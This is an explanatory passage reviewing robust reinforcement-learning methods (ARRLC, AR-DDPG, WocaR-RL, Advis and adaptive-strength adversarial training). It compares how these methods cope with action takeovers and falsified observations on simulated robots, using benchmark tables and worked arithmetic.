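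ARRLC was trained with κ = 0.2 on the cliff and on the inverted pendulum, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The learned policies were then tested with random actions and with a fixed attacker, who always stepped down on the cliff grid and pushed the cart left. ARRLC collected much more reward than a similar algorithm without protection, and it converged faster than the 2019 method on both problems.

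It's hard to say how much of that speed came from the attacks. ARRLC also builds a model of the environment, recalculates its whole table after every episode and favors actions it has little data on. Any of these would help it learn faster than a method that updates one table entry per step.

In a small problem, a designer can also get the necessary data without attacks. The agent can act on 37 squares of the cliff grid and has four actions on each. If a simulator can start from any square, 148 single steps show the result of every action, and repeated sweeps then give the robust values for any κ below 1. When the values are stored in a table, attacks during training are just one way to ensure that the data include harmful actions.

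### What happened with neural networks

A robot whose joints can apply any force within a range has infinitely many actions, so a table can't list all their values to be searched for the highest and lowest. Tessler and colleagues ran an early test of takeovers in such problems. They started from DDPG, a standard method that uses two neural networks. The actor takes the state and outputs an action, and the critic estimates that action's Q-value.

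AR-DDPG adds an adversary network that also outputs an action. The critic learns the value of the same mixture of agent and adversary as in the takeover game. Training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate and the adversary's weights to lower it. In most of the experiments, the adversary's actions actually took effect during training.

The design follows an algorithm for small problems with a known model. Each round, the algorithm finds the agent's best reply to the current adversary, then moves the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way towards the most harmful reply. Tessler and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance from the robust values by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, this factor is 0.99, so the distance shrinks by at least 1% per round. Neural networks only approximate these steps, so the proof does not apply to them, and the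 researchers call the neural-network version a heuristic.

AR-DDPG was tuned on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The tuning covered takeover probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, several ratios of actor updates to adversary updates, and three kinds of exploration, with five training runs per setting. The agents were then tested without an adversary, on robots lighter or heavier than the one in training. Results were best with takeover probabilities between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse on either side.

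For the other simulated robots, they kept a probability of 0.1 and ten actor updates per adversary update. In most of these tasks, AR-DDPG did better than DDPG when the robot's mass changed or random actions replaced some of its own. The same was true of their noisy version, in which the adversary shifts every action a little instead of replacing some.

Both versions usually did better than DDPG even when nothing disturbed the robot. No robust policy can beat the best ordinary policy when there is no attack, so DDPG must have missed it, and training with an adversary helped the agent get closer to it. The adversary probably helped by forcing the agent to explore. On Hopper, AR-DDPG beat DDPG even without any exploration noise of its own.

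On the inverted pendulum, AR-DDPG did worse than DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned for Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole. ARRLC later worked on a pendulum task with a takeover probability of 0.2, so the task can be learned despite takeovers.

Another of their results also departed from the theory. In the takeover game, it makes no difference which side commits first, so training the adversary more than the actor should lead to the same policy as training the actor more. In practice, training the adversary more gave worse results, possibly because the total amount of training stayed the same and the actor therefore had fewer updates.

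### Training the network without an attacker

Tessler and colleagues then tested the central idea of the 2019 method. They kept the adversary network and the critic's robust target but collected all the data with the actor's own policy, so the adversary's actions now appeared only in the calculations, as in Q(κ).

When the adversary's actions were not carried out during training, the noisy version kept nearly all of its advantage over DDPG. Carrying them out only made it slightly more stable. The takeover version lost its advantage, which depended on both the robust target and an adversary that acted during training. Tessler and colleagues found this surprising.

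A likely reason is that the critic had no data on the actions it had to evaluate. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, the actor chooses 0.5, and it explores actions from 0.3 to 0.7. In the noisy version, an adversary with a weight of 0.1 that pushes towards −1 changes the action to 0.35, which is within the range the critic was trained on. In the takeover version, the machine carries out −1, and the critic has to estimate its value by extrapolating from very different actions. Training then moves the adversary towards the action with the lowest estimate, which may be the one with the largest error.

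A grid-world agent has less of this difficulty. When it explores, it is as likely to step off the cliff as to move in any other direction, so its table eventually contains the correct value for that step. But a robot that explores by slightly varying its current best movement may never try the movement that would knock it over.

But the lost exploration could explain the result equally well. If much of the takeover version's advantage came from the adversary's help in exploring, removing the adversary would remove that advantage, however good the critic was. The two versions also used different exploration schemes and training ratios, so the type of disturbance may not be the only reason their results differ.

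The main experiments measured how well agents coped with random actions and changed masses, not with an attacker who had learned to harm them. The test is therefore stronger evidence about general performance than about protection against takeovers. But it did directly test a neural network learning from a target that allows for takeovers when none happen in training, and the result was unfavorable to the method. This suggests that the success of Q(κ) in grid worlds doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks.

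Instead of training against an attacker, a designer could occasionally force a random action in the simulator, anywhere in the permitted range, and let the critic learn from the result. This would give the critic data on extreme actions, but most random actions would be less harmful than the worst one. In a robot with many joints, random choices would also rarely produce a harmful combination.

### Worst cases within a small range

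Later researchers have had more success training without attacks, but mostly against disturbances that keep the agent's actions close to its own choices. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential example, WocaR-RL, which is designed for attackers who falsify what the agent observes. These attackers can change each observation only slightly, so they can only make the agent take actions it would choose in some similar situation.

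WocaR-RL calculates limits on how far a false observation can shift the policy network's output. The actions within these limits form a set F(s′) for the next state s′, and a separate critic learns from the target

r + γ min over a′ in F(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

This is like Q(κ) with κ = 1, except that the attacker chooses from a small calculated set of actions instead of all of them. The set may include a few actions that no false observation could cause, so the critic's values should be slightly too low. Training then favours actions with high values under both this critic and the usual one.

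WocaR-RL also trains the policy to react less to small changes in what it observes, especially in states where a mistake would do a lot of harm. It measures this harm as the difference between the state's highest and lowest Q-values, which also determines the deduction in Q(κ).

On a simulated walking robot, WocaR-RL earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, which trained a second agent as the attacker. WocaR-RL also took about half as many training steps and half as much time. Liang and colleagues noticed that the earlier method's robot learned to hop on one leg, perhaps because it had adapted to one particular attacker, while theirs learned to lower its body. They also described an extension to attacks on actions, but their main experiments used only false observations.

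*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* applies a similar idea to actions. The attacker adds a disturbance δ to every action, and no part of δ may be larger than a limit d, which was between 0.1 and 0.3 in training. The target for the robust critic is

r + γ min over |δ| ≤ d of Q(s′, a′ + δ)

The program searches for the worst δ by gradient descent on the critic's output, so it needs no adversary network and never carries out an attack. A second critic learns the ordinary values, and the program trains the policy to increase a weighted average of the two critics' values. When the critics' updates to the policy conflict, the program removes the part of each update that works against the other.

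The researchers combined this method with TD3, an improved form of DDPG, and compared the result with agents trained against an adversary, as Tessler and colleagues proposed. Each cell of the table gives the average return without an attack, then under the strongest attack. For the adversarially trained agents, the table shows the better result of the takeover and noisy versions.

| Simulated robot | TD3 | Trained against an adversary | TD3 with a robust critic |
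|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The agents with a robust critic did best in every column, including the tests without attacks. Under the strongest attack, however, their lead over the next best method was clear only on Ant, and was smaller than the reported uncertainty on the other three robots. The lead was larger under a weaker attack that minimised the ordinary Q-value at each step without accounting for later attacks.

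Agents trained against an adversary did badly here even without an attack, whereas Tessler and colleagues had found the opposite. TD3 is a stronger baseline than DDPG, but that can't explain a return of 705 on Ant. The settings may not have suited that robot, as with the pendulum in 2019. The results of training against an adversary seem to depend heavily on such settings.

The experiments also show why the robust critic has to look more than one step ahead. The researchers trained a version with PPO, another standard algorithm, and replaced its robust critic with an ordinary one. The agent still considered the worst disturbance at the current step but assumed no interference afterwards. On Hopper under the strongest attack, its return fell from 2,575 to 1,852.

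These results agree with the noisy half of the 2019 test. A critic can evaluate small disturbances well from ordinary experience, because the agent has already tried similar actions. The results don't show whether a critic can do the same in the harder case of takeovers, where the worst action may be far from anything the agent would do.

### Reweighting ordinary experience

A more recent method estimates the worst case without a robust critic. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, also study attackers who falsify observations by a limited amount. Their method, Advis, assigns an importance weight to each recorded episode. The weight is higher if an attack would have made the episode's actions more likely.

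Advis calculates each step's ratio using limits on the policy network's output, like those in WocaR-RL. It assumes the false observation that would have made the recorded action least likely if the action turned out better than expected, and most likely if it turned out worse. An episode's weight is the product of these ratios over all its steps, and the weighted average of the episodes' returns estimates the agent's return under attack.

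Such products of weights quickly become very large or close to zero. To limit this, Andam and colleagues use short stretches of an episode, cap the largest weights or divide the weights by their sum, and gradually increase the size of the assumed attack during training.

They didn't apply the method to takeovers, but the arithmetic extends easily to them. Suppose an attacker takes over on 10% of steps and always chooses the same action, which the agent itself takes 2.5% of the time. The ratio for that action is 0.9 + 0.1/0.025 = 4.9, and for every other action it is 0.9. Both are much smaller than the weight of 40 for an attacker who is always in control. The variance of the product is about 26 over ten steps, which a large dataset could average out, but about 200 trillion over a hundred steps. The mixture target, with its one-step updates, needs no such weights, but neither approach works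 if the agent never takes the attacker's action.

### Testing against thousands of attackers

Andam and colleagues also give reason to doubt many earlier claims of robustness. Researchers usually test a finished agent by training attackers against it, and an attacker's strength depends on settings such as its learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained 432 attackers of one type against each of six defences, and the settings that produced the strongest attackers mostly differed from one defence to another. An agent can therefore look robust because nobody found the right attack settings.

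The main comparison used 2,328 attackers per agent, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The table gives each agent's return without an attack and against the most damaging attacker.

| Simulated robot | WocaR-RL | Best other earlier method under attack | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,666 / −89 | 4,054 / 4,028 | 4,781 / 4,111 |
| Hopper | 3,317 / 596 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,600 / 1,569 |
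| Walker2d | 6,403 / 185 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

WocaR-RL had the lowest return under attack on all three robots, although it had been the strongest method in its own paper's tests. The larger number of attackers is one possible reason. The conditions were also different, because Andam and colleagues wrote new versions of all the methods, used small networks and trained every method for two million steps.

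Advis had the highest worst-case return on each robot, but its lead is uncertain because each method had only three training runs. The lead was only 2% on HalfCheetah, and results on Walker2d varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Another method also did better on Walker2d when Andam and colleagues averaged over more than the worst 2% of attackers. When nobody attacked, Advis's return was between 16% and 28% below that of the best method on each robot.

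To test a neural network's protection against takeovers, a researcher has to train the attacker too, and a weak attacker would make any method look good. The 2019 grid-world tests didn't have this weakness, because the worst action is easy to find in a small table.

### Attacks that leave something to learn

Some researchers still prefer to attack the agent during training, but more carefully. Schott and colleagues adjust the strength of the attack so that the agent can still obtain a chosen share of the return. They tested a neural-network version of this method on HalfCheetah, attacking only the robot's observations. They started with an agent that could already run and trained it for another 30 million steps.

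Agents trained against one fixed attack strength coped well with that strength but poorly with much weaker or stronger attacks. Training against random strengths gave more even protection. The adjusted attacks worked best, and the best share to preserve was 60%. The agent trained with that share beat the others at every attack strength tested and also earned a higher return when nobody attacked.

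To choose the right attack strength, the program needs a critic that can predict the agent's return at any strength, including those too high or too low to be useful for training. Schott and colleagues therefore draw strengths from the whole range, mostly below the level that preserves the chosen share, and sometimes go beyond the normal maximum. The critic also has to keep learning as the agent changes. If its estimates go out of date, the attacks can shrink to nothing or jump to full strength, and the agent may lose the protection it had gained.
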